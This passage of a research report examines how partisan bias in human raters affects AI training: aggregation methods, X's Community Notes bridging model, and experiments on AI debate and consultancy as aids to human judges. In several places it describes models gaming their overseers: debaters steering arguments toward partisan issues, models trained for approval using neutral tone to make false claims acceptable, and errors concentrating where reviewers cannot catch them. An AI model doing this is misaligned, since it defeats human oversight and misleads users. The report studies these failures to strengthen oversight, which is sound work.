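The method does no worse than a majority vote on these 100 claims. The harm comes when the developer uses its estimates of rater accuracy on other claims. If one Party A rater disagrees with two Party B raters about a new claim, a majority vote sides with Party B. If the developer treats the Party A rater as 99% accurate rather than perfect, the Dawid–Skene method favours Party A by 99 to 2.25, or 44 to 1. The odds should be even, because in this example the parties are equally likely to be right when they disagree.

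Balancing the panel by party doesn't solve this, because the method tends to favour whichever party's raters agree more with one another. In Gallup's October 2024 poll, Republicans agreed with one another about crime more than Democrats did, but were more often wrong. If a panel repeated that pattern across many questions, the method could rate the less accurate party's raters as more reliable.

The aggregation method GLAD estimates each item's difficulty as well as each rater's reliability. When raters split by party, it might treat a claim as difficult even if the claim is easy to check and one party rejects the answer. A better remedy is to estimate reliability from claims with well-established answers, separately for claims that help and hurt the rater's party. The developer would then measure each rater's accuracy rather than their agreement with other raters, although the results might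 not carry over to claims that nobody can easily check.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The Dawid–Skene method needs many verdicts from the same raters. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that works for a single question. People answer the question and predict how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

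*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* illustrates the rule with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles. Most of Nevada is east of most of California, so people often say yes, but Reno is actually about 86 miles further west. Suppose that 70% say yes and 30% say no. Those who say yes find the answer obvious and predict that 90% of people will agree. Those who say no know that the map misleads people, and predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is:

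0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%

Only 70% said yes, which is fewer than predicted. "No" got 30% of the votes when people expected 13%, so the rule selects "no".

The rule works because an answer should get more votes if it is true than if it is false. Suppose 95% of people would say yes if Reno were east of Los Angeles, and 70% would say yes if it weren't. People who aren't certain should predict a yes vote between 70% and 95%. The actual yes vote will be higher than they predicted if Reno is east of Los Angeles, and lower if it isn't.

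MIT News reports that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority votes in tests that included US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. These questions gave people little reason to favour a political side.

On a contested claim, people may predict others' answers from what they know about the parties, which is not evidence of whether the claim is true. If a panel split evenly between the parties answered the crime question as Gallup's respondents did in 2024, 59.5% would wrongly say crime is up. If everyone on the panel had seen the poll, they would all predict 59.5%, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular.

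Small errors in the predictions could then decide the result. If Republicans predict that 80% of the panel will say crime is up and Democrats predict 45%, the average prediction is 62.5%. This is above the actual share, so the rule correctly selects "not up". If Republicans instead predict 70%, the average is 57.5%, which is below the actual share, and the rule selects "up". The two cases differ only in how much Republicans overestimate support for their own view.

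Raters who understand the rule could also manipulate it by predicting that few people will agree with them, which makes their own answer look surprisingly popular. A developer could discourage this by paying for accurate predictions, but a party split that raters predict accurately would still provide little evidence about the facts.

### Giving confident raters more weight

Another option is to ask raters how sure they are. AISI lists confidence weighting as an open research question for AI training. A developer could give less weight to the choices a rater is unsure about, or to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy.

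Suppose six raters call a claim true with 60% confidence and four call it false with 95% confidence. Weighting each vote by confidence gives 3.6 for "true" and 3.8 for "false", so the minority wins. This improves on a simple majority vote if the four have checked the claim and the six are guessing, but not if the four are committed partisans. Stein and colleagues' experiments with unfamiliar political claims suggest that partisans are often confident when they are wrong.

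Confidence was a weak guide to the right answer even on the less political questions that Prelec and colleagues used. According to MIT News, their rule made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted votes, a bigger improvement than over majority votes. If both comparisons used the same questions, weighting votes by confidence produced about 4% more errors than counting them equally.

A developer who still wants to use confidence should first check whether each rater's confidence matches their accuracy on political claims as well as neutral ones. A rater who is right 90% of the time when 90% sure about geography may be right much less often when equally sure about crime.

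### How bridging works

Bridging looks for approval that shared politics can't explain. X's model doesn't need to know anyone's party, because it works out who tends to agree with whom from their ratings of notes. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and uses this formula:

predicted rating = general mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater position × note position)

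Raters who like the same notes get similar positions on a line that runs through zero. The model multiplies the rater's position by the note's, so it predicts a higher rating when both are on the same side of zero and a lower one when they are on opposite sides. A note's helpfulness is the approval left over after accounting for these positions and for how lenient the raters are.

The model is fitted by finding the values that best predict the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), the penalty is five times as heavy on helpfulness, leniency and the general mean as on the positions. The model therefore uses positions to account for as much approval as possible before raising a note's helpfulness value.

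X's basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness reaches 0.40 and its position is within 0.5 of zero, though the full system has further checks. Suppose 90 raters have a position of +1, 10 have a position of −1, all are equally lenient, and the general mean is 0.3. Without the penalties, the model would score two notes as follows.

| | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Overall approval | Note position | Note helpfulness |
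|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Two-sided note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For the one-sided note, the predicted rating must be 1 at +1 and 0 at −1. The midpoint is 0.5, and subtracting the general mean of 0.3 leaves a helpfulness of 0.2. For the two-sided note, the midpoint is 0.8 and the helpfulness is 0.5. Only the two-sided note would appear, even though the one-sided note has more approval overall. Unlike a majority vote, bridging doesn't favor a note just because the larger group approves of it.

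In the US, the notes' positions closely match party politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

A change at X allowed a rough comparison between bridging and majority voting. Until the end of February 2022, the platform classed a note as helpful if at least 84% of raters approved of it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after X switched to bridging. After the switch, the estimated positions of raters and notes became less sharply divided into two camps, but the system reached a verdict on fewer notes.

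It is less clear that bridging selected better notes. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes averaged higher for helpfulness (28.8 compared with 15.5), but a difference of that size could easily have been due to chance. Helpfulness also isn't the same as accuracy, and the pool of contributors was changing at the same time.

### What bridging leaves out

Most proposed notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined notes written up to March 2025 and found that 12.0% of those calling a post misleading reached helpful status, which a note needs to appear. Another 2.8% were rated not helpful, and the remaining 85.2% never got a clear verdict. In the US, 39.0% of notes about scams and impersonation reached helpful status, compared with 6.0% of notes about presidential candidates and parties and 5.5% of notes about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

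Many of those notes may have deserved to fail, and others simply had too few ratings. But some good notes with plenty of ratings also fail. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes and judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. Only two appeared, so at least nine good notes stayed hidden. The misleading posts left without notes included false claims that Democrats stole the 2020 election. The sample is small, and the accuracy labels depend on the analysts' judgement.

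A note can also disappear after passing the test. Chuai and colleagues report that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024 later lost their helpful status. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear than other notes. Once a note appeared, raters with views similar to the writer's became more supportive of it, while those with opposing views became more negative.

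Chuai and colleagues attribute much of the loss to polarised rating rather than poor notes. When they removed the opposing raters' later ratings and reran the algorithm, the estimated helpfulness of the lost notes rose substantially. Opposing raters also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources. These results make partisanship a plausible cause, but removing a note's most likely critics would tend to raise its score even if their criticism were fair. A developer could avoid some of the problem by having raters judge AI answers before they see anyone else's judgement.

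Bridging also gives active volunteers more influence. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of ratings, and that the most active raters were also the most polarised. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the ten most active people out of about 1.3 million, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their helpful status. Some of those notes may have lost it because they had fewer ratings, so the result doesn't show that the ten people were biased. A developer can limit this influence by capping the number of answers each rater judges.

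### When honest raters aren't enough

Even if every rater is honest, bridging needs many overlapping ratings to separate helpfulness from politics. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, using simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

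The researchers then simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, with ratings spread as unevenly as they are on X. The algorithm now withheld more than 40% of helpful notes in every condition, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the ones it published were unhelpful.

These percentages may exaggerate the practical harm. The simulation counts a note as helpful if its true score is above the cut-off, so withholding a note that barely qualifies counts as much as withholding an excellent one. The two simulations also differed in how widely the notes' true helpfulness varied, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole change. Still, the second simulation averaged 92 ratings per note, and a developer who collects only three or four ratings per AI answer would have far less information about each answer.

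### More than one kind of disagreement

X's bridging model places everyone on a single line, but people who disagree about politics may agree in their distrust of public health agencies or official statistics. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with two positions for each rater and note instead of one. On ratings held back from fitting, the second position reduced prediction error by 6%, and adding a third barely helped.

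The first dimension looked like left–right politics. The researchers interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine were furthest from its centre. To test whether it merely reflected those topics, they estimated raters' positions without any notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine. Raters' positions on the second dimension still helped predict how they rated the excluded notes. That test didn't establish that the dimension was trust, and differences in leniency, region or language may explain part of it.

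Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right. X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second dimension to X's model wouldn't be enough to get the latter published, because their helpfulness scores were low with or without it. X would also have to change its publication rule. Requiring agreement on both dimensions would be stricter than the current rule, while requiring it on either would be more lenient.

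A panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats may still reject an accurate crime figure by a large bipartisan majority if most of its members distrust official statistics. Balancing the panel by trust as well might reveal the disagreement, but the developer still wouldn't know which side was right.

### Notes written by AI

AI systems now write some Community Notes, but people still rate them. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the free-market think tank R Street Institute, examined notes from September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X displayed 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. The gap was wider for political notes, with X displaying 15.8% of those by AI and 5.7% of those by people.

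The overall comparison is somewhat unfair to human writers. The AI accounts always called the post misleading, but human writers argued in about 18% of their notes that the post was not misleading, and X doesn't intend to display those notes. Excluding them would raise the human rate to at most 10.9%, still well below the AI rate. The AI accounts may also have chosen easier posts.

The raters' reasons suggest that tone explains much of the AI notes' advantage. Combining Purnell's percentages, raters called AI notes argumentative or biased in about 6.7% of all ratings, compared with 11.8% for human notes. They called notes incorrect at much closer rates, 10.1% for AI notes and 11.2% for human ones. The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one, such as when the note fact-checked a joke.

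Neutral wording can help people accept an accurate correction they would otherwise reject. But Purnell measured approval, not accuracy. Rewarding a model for passing a bridging test could also train it to use a neutral tone to make false claims more acceptable.

### Unwelcome truths and shared errors

Gallup's crime question shows how bridging can avoid an error without finding the truth. Suppose everyone who told Gallup that crime was up would approve a note saying so, and everyone else would approve a note saying it wasn't. As in the earlier example, the table assumes a general mean of 0.3, no penalties, and party positions of +1 and −1.

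| Note | Republicans approving | Democrats approving | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: "Crime is up" | 90% | 29% | 0.295 |
| October 2024: "Crime is not up" | 10% | 71% | 0.105 |
| November 2026: "Crime is up" | 35% | 45% | 0.10 |
| November 2026: "Crime is not up" | 65% | 55% | 0.30 |

None of the notes reaches 0.40. In 2024, this is better than a balanced majority vote, which would have endorsed the false note. In 2026, bridging does worse than a majority vote because it withholds an accurate note that most people in both parties would approve. The exact scores depend on the assumed general mean, but any rule that requires broad approval will reject some truths that one side dislikes.

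Bridging also can't correct an error that both parties share. If 80% of each party believed an outdated statistic, a note repeating it would have a helpfulness score of 0.5 and would appear, as would an accurate note with the same ratings. In the error model from the previous section, bridging is designed to remove the party slant, b, but it leaves the shared error, c.

X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to say something when a user asks about crime. If the developer trains only on claims that pass a bridging test, the model gets little guidance on contested ones. If the developer instead uses the helpfulness score as a reward, training may favor vague replies. If 75% of each party approved of a reply saying that the crime picture is complicated, it would score 0.45, higher than any note in the table.

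### Keeping the disagreement visible

Some methods preserve disagreement among raters that a single label would hide. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, which trains a model to predict how each rater would label an item. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six Democrats and six Republicans. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their labels and combines them. It can repeat the draw to measure how much the result depends on which raters it picks.

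With a conventional classifier, the make-up of the rater pool determines whose view prevails, often without the developer noticing. With jury learning, the developer chooses the jury explicitly and can change it to see whether the verdict changes. If a claim passes with seven Democrats and five Republicans but fails with the numbers reversed, the label depends on party. No choice of jury can make the claim true, so jury learning is better suited to deciding whose standards of offensiveness a model should follow than to deciding whether crime has risen. It also relies on predictions of how raters would label a claim, which may be poor for raters who have labelled few items or for new kinds of claim.

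Distributional preference learning, which Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2023, changes the reward model instead. It estimates a range of possible scores for each reply, rather than the single score an ordinary reward model gives, to reflect influences on raters' choices that the data don't record, such as party affiliation. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that an average may hide a serious disagreement.

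How a developer responds to a partisan split in ratings can determine which reply is chosen. Suppose an accurate reply would score 9 out of 10 with Party A's raters and 2 with Party B's, while a vague reply would score 5 with both. In a balanced panel, the accurate reply has the higher average, 5.5 compared with 5. A cautious developer might choose the reply with the higher minimum score, to avoid answers that some people strongly dislike. That can make sense when the dislike is a sign of danger, but here it would select the vague reply and let Party B's raters block the accurate one.

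A wide range of ratings doesn't have to come from partisanship. Raters may have interpreted the question differently, or some may have rewarded detail while others wanted a short answer. A developer can check these explanations if they record each rater's party and reasons, but can only guess if they keep just the distribution of ratings.

### What should a model do with a split verdict?

When raters split, the developer should find out why they disagree rather than automatically adopt an answer that gives both sides equal weight. If half the raters say crime rose and half say it fell, that doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that it rose.

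When good evidence settles the question, the model should give the answer and its source, even if one party dislikes the answer. For crime in 2025, it could cite the FBI's estimate that violent crime fell. If the user asked about public opinion or seemed puzzled by the disagreement, it could add that many Americans thought crime was rising. The developer should train this answer on the official figures and use raters to judge other qualities, such as clarity.

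Sometimes both sides have a reasonable case because the evidence is mixed, as with the two federal sources on crime in 2023. A good answer would report both findings and explain how the sources differ. If the evidence supports a probability, the model should give that rather than the share of raters who chose each answer.

Other splits come from questions that combine facts with values, such as whether crime is a serious problem. A model can report the crime rate and its recent trend, then explain that people disagree about how much crime is tolerable. The developer can follow Coyne's advice to collect separate ratings for separate questions, asking raters whether the figures are accurate and whether the reply treats the competing values fairly.

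If nobody can establish the answer with reasonable effort, the developer should leave the claim out of any training that rewards accuracy. The claim can still be useful for teaching a model to say what is known, what isn't, and what evidence would settle the matter. The developer should keep the individual ratings, because later evidence may show that one side was right or that both were wrong.

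## Can AI assistance correct biased human judges?

AI assistance can make human judges more accurate, but there is little evidence so far that it corrects partisan error. In two experiments, people judged claims more accurately after a debate between two AI systems, but neither experiment grouped people by party. Advice from a single AI tends to move people towards its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

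### Debate on COVID-19 claims

The case for debate is that a falsehood should be harder to defend than the truth when an equally skilled opponent is looking for flaws. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on judges who already had strong views. They surveyed 650 people in the US and chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

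The researchers used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating, then went through one of two procedures. In debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either copy. In consultancy, the judge could question a single copy, which argued for one answer that was right about half the time. After either procedure, the judge answered again. The AI systems could cite reliable and unreliable web sources, but judges had only the arguments to rely on. The researchers ran 448 sessions of each procedure.

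| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Gap between final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical judges. These figures are the differences in accuracy between debate and consultancy, but they are easy to misread as gains from debate. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them 7.5 points less accurate. For sceptical judges, the difference is not statistically significant, and 2.7 of the 4.7 points were present before the judges read any arguments.

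Judges also weren't randomly assigned to consultancy or debate. All 68 did consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for debate, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were more practised and probably more careful, which could account for some of debate's advantage. This objection applies less to the 7-point rise because it compares judges with their own earlier answers, though careful judges may also learn more from a debate.

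Much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from turning fewer right answers into wrong ones. Mainstream judges made that switch in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so even after debate, judges' confidence was only a slightly useful guide to whether they were right.

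### Were the sceptics partisans?

Republicans were on average more doubtful than Democrats about COVID-19 vaccines and masks, so the sceptical group probably leaned Republican. But the researchers chose people for their beliefs, and many Republicans got vaccinated while some Democrats refused. A person might distrust vaccines because of a bad experience with a doctor and have no party loyalty. The researchers asked about political stance, but their analysis of the human judges used it only as a statistical control for the consultancy sessions.

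Many of the claims don't obviously help either party. One was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. To measure evaluator partisanship, the researchers would have had to compare verdicts on claims that help Republicans with those on claims that help Democrats.

Debate also had little difference in accuracy to correct, since mainstream judges began the debate sessions only 2.2 points ahead of sceptics and ended them 2.1 points ahead. The two groups may still have made opposite mistakes, for instance if sceptics rejected true claims about vaccines while mainstream judges accepted exaggerated ones. Overall accuracy wouldn't show whether this happened or whether debate reduced it. The study is good evidence that debate can help people with strong beliefs, but it provides little evidence about whether debate can bring two camps with opposite errors closer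 to the truth.

### Debate on unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test in which 507 people each judged only one exchange. The claims were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, supplied the arguments.

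Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who went through consultancy. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. If many of their first answers were guesses, accuracy would have moved towards 50% even without the debate. The percentages also imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

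Combining verdicts helped further. When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

These false beliefs may have been easier to give up than partisan ones, since few people's political identity depends on supersonic aircraft. Participants who were less confident before the debate seemed to gain slightly more from it, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, debate may help less with contested claims, because Stein and colleagues found that partisans are often confident when they are wrong.

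### What if the AI is usually right?

Consultancy is a low bar for debate to clear, because the consultant is wrong half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges ended up right in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. If the consultant had been right about 75% of claims, and judges had responded to it in the same way, their accuracy would have been:

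0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%

That is slightly better than the 70% that judges achieved with debate. On these figures, debate beats a single adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. But the judges would still have accepted most of the adviser's falsehoods, which are the errors oversight is meant to catch.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that the AI was usually but not always right. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned an OpenAI language model and answered again. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly, and chose each person's four so that it had answered three correctly. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for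 both answers, in effect a very short debate.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by copying the AI's original answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, with no significant overall advantage. However, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the AI's original answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs repeating. It is still important, and it could easily be missed in overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a 16-point gain on those would add just 4 points to the total.

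Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the AI's original answer was wrong, but some of these successes owed little to their own scrutiny. In 20 of them, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, participants got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. These methods may work less well against a more capable model, which could be wrong without contradicting itself.

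In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people internet access and more time. They had 106 freelancers in the UK answer 48 questions each. The freelancers read an AI's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Freelancers with the suggestions scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without. The suggestions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help.

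After doing their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suspect confirmation bias. People who found support for any part of the AI's answer may have come to trust its conclusion, which would make them more likely to accept an answer with nine accurate statements and one decisive mistake.

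Ten other people did the research without AI assistance and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 for people who saw only the AI's answer. Two of the ten outscored all 106 people who had help. The group was small and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, but the wide spread of its scores suggests that seeing the AI's answer made people's results more alike. That could be a serious drawback for a panel, which relies on its raters making different mistakes.

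An earlier study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had more encouraging results, with people working with an AI outperforming both people alone and the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found signs that, on the factual questions, people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI. This strategy works only if people can tell when they know something. A partisan who is sure of a false answer would overrule the AI when its help was most needed.

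### One assistant for both parties

Partisans might also reject advice from an AI that seems to support the other side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested this with 705 Americans in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*. They built chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, limited each one's searches to left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets, and instructed it to reflect that outlook. Participants rated how much they trusted political headlines, asked a chatbot about them, and rated them again.

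People's trust in true headlines rose and their trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics differed from their own. The chatbot's politics made a difference only for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant, where trust rose less if the chatbot was distant too. But people also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or gave an inconclusive answer.

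An assistant that both parties follow can therefore narrow the partisan gap while making the panel less accurate. Suppose 80% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats would accept a false claim, and the assistant wrongly endorses it. If 60% of each party's raters follow the assistant and the rest keep their own opinions, 92% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats will accept the claim. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 24, but the share of a balanced panel that is wrong rises from 50% to 80%. In the error model, the assistant has reduced the party slant, b, and increased the shared error, c.

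Here too, a developer could record each rater's own verdict before showing them the assistant's answer. If raters from the two parties agree only after seeing that answer, their agreement mostly reflects what the assistant told them.

### Can debate tolerate judges' errors?

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which the AI Security Institute's Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, sets out what would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. It treats judges' random errors as harmless because they should average out during training, but it requires a limit on judges' systematic error and leaves open how low that limit must be. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found such error in a study of 369 judges, where presentation unrelated to the evidence shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

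In 2025, Irving proposed a form of debate that could tolerate some systematic error. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones, so it accepts only arguments that would hold up whichever questions those are.

1. One AI debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true. Another, Bob, tries to refute it. A human answers the smaller questions on which their dispute depends.
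2. Bob chooses a rule for rejecting some of the human's answers. Wherever the rule applies, Bob can replace the human's answer with a different one.
3. The rule may apply to no more than a fraction ε of questions.
4. Alice wins only if the argument still holds after Bob's replacements.

Bob's rule could be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking it whether to reject the human's answer to each question. Testing the copy on a sample of questions would show whether it stays within the limit.

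If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the statement is robust to that many errors. Suppose Alice claims that violent crime fell last year. If her argument depends on a single human judgment, that the police figures are reliable, Bob can reverse that judgment and win. If she also has a survey of victims and hospital records, and any two of the three sources are enough, Bob has to reverse at least two judgments, which may exceed the limit. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited abilities, as real AI systems do.

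Partisan error is a hard case for this method because it clusters on recognisable topics. A judge who gets very few questions wrong overall might still get half the questions on crime or immigration wrong. It therefore matters a great deal which set of questions ε is measured over. Irving considers two possibilities: the questions people ordinarily face, and the questions trained debaters end up putting to the judge.

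For example, suppose contested claims make up 1% of ordinary questions, and judges get half of them wrong but make no other errors. They are then wrong on 0.5% of ordinary questions, so setting ε at 1% seems more than sufficient. In debates about politics, however, contested claims might make up 40% of the questions, and judges would be wrong on 20% of all questions.

If Bob may reject 1% of the questions that come up in these debates, he can reject far too few to cover the judges' errors, and Alice could win with a falsehood that suits the judge's party. A limit of 1% of ordinary questions would let him reject every contested claim. He could then reverse all the judge's answers about crime, including the correct ones, which would make the method safe on these topics but useless, because Alice could never establish a true claim that depended on those answers.

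Training could also steer debaters towards the questions that judges get wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimising AI-written research for human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Similarly, a debater that wins by appealing to party loyalty would have an incentive to turn the argument to partisan issues.

One advantage of the clustering is that developers often know which topics are contested. Irving's method is for errors in unknown places, and Irving hopes that developers can deal with known ones by other means. On contested topics, they could answer questions from official records instead of asking a judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also raises the possibility of letting debaters block types of claim on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Blocking a topic would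 prevent partisan errors on it, but would also prevent debate from settling anything that depends on it.

### How large is the fraction?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned whether anyone could find ε by experiment. Many of the questions that a debate would put to people have no known right answer to compare their answers with.

Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy, in which Alice and Bob debate one particular computer program before a judge who can tell whether any program will eventually stop running. Bob can reverse every answer that bears on that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. Alice loses unless she can prove her point without the judge. The same thing happens in debates about contested claims if the limit on how many answers Bob can reverse is set as a fraction of ordinary questions.

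Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with more time. Comparing ordinary judges with these teams would give some idea of ε, provided the developer knows which questions to sample. Another option, which Irving admitted "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.

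Spending more may not help enough with political claims. Fact-checkers are the obvious experts, but in Lim's draft two fact-checking organisations disagreed about whether about a fifth of the statements were true or false. If each statement was one or the other, at least one organisation was wrong whenever they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 10%. An answer key with that many errors couldn't confirm that judges are wrong on only 1% of questions. Setting ε to the amount of error the system can withstand avoids the need for an answer key, but it doesn't measure how much error the judges make.

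### Do AI judges escape the problem?

A developer could instead replace the human judge with an AI. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a persona based on each human judge, including age, education, political stance and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, these persona judges were right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

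The personas may not have given GPT-4o the biases of the people it was imitating, so this may not be good evidence that debate corrects biased AI judges. After debates, persona judges agreed with their human counterparts on 66.1% of verdicts. Two unrelated judges who were right 78% and 70% of the time would agree on about 61% (0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30), so the imitation was loose. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judges slightly more often, at 67.9%. It is also unclear why a persona made GPT-4o more accurate.

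Carro and colleagues got worse results with AI judges that clearly adopted a false belief. They instructed the judges to hold a false general view of a topic, then asked about a specific claim before and after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain, from 4% to 20%. The low accuracy may partly reflect obedience, because the instructions told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the reasons were good enough.

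Using more AI judges didn't solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues made panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, seven judges did not do significantly better than three, and a majority that shared a false belief usually kept it. Discussion could make judgments worse. In panels of three, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, mistaken minorities switched more often than correct ones, but the researchers had also given those judges varied personas, which may explain the difference.

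A real AI judge could have a slant without being told to. Fulay and colleagues' reward models developed one after training on apolitical facts. AI judges can also react to the name of a party. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave four language models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. The models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration, once with no party named and once with each of four parties named. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17 percentage points more likely, and naming the Greens made a "positive" label 14 points more likely.

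In an earlier experiment with the same statements, only these two parties' names significantly affected human coders. The language models also reacted to the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties. By one estimate, the Greens' name affected the models about twice as much as it affected people (46 points compared with 22), but that estimate uses a different statistical method from the 14-point figure.

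These labels describe a statement's attitude, not whether it is true. A party's name is reasonable evidence of what the party means by a vague promise of "modern" immigration policy, but not of whether crime fell. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently. A developer can test an AI judge, like a human one, by changing only the party's name, and can remove the names if the verdict changes.

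Early comparisons of AI and human verdicts on political claims don't establish how accurate AI judges are. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) draws on a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 assessed 40 political headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. The paper reports that ChatGPT recognised 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. It was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and called the other 20% false. A judge like this would wrongly reject more claims from the party whose claims were more often true.

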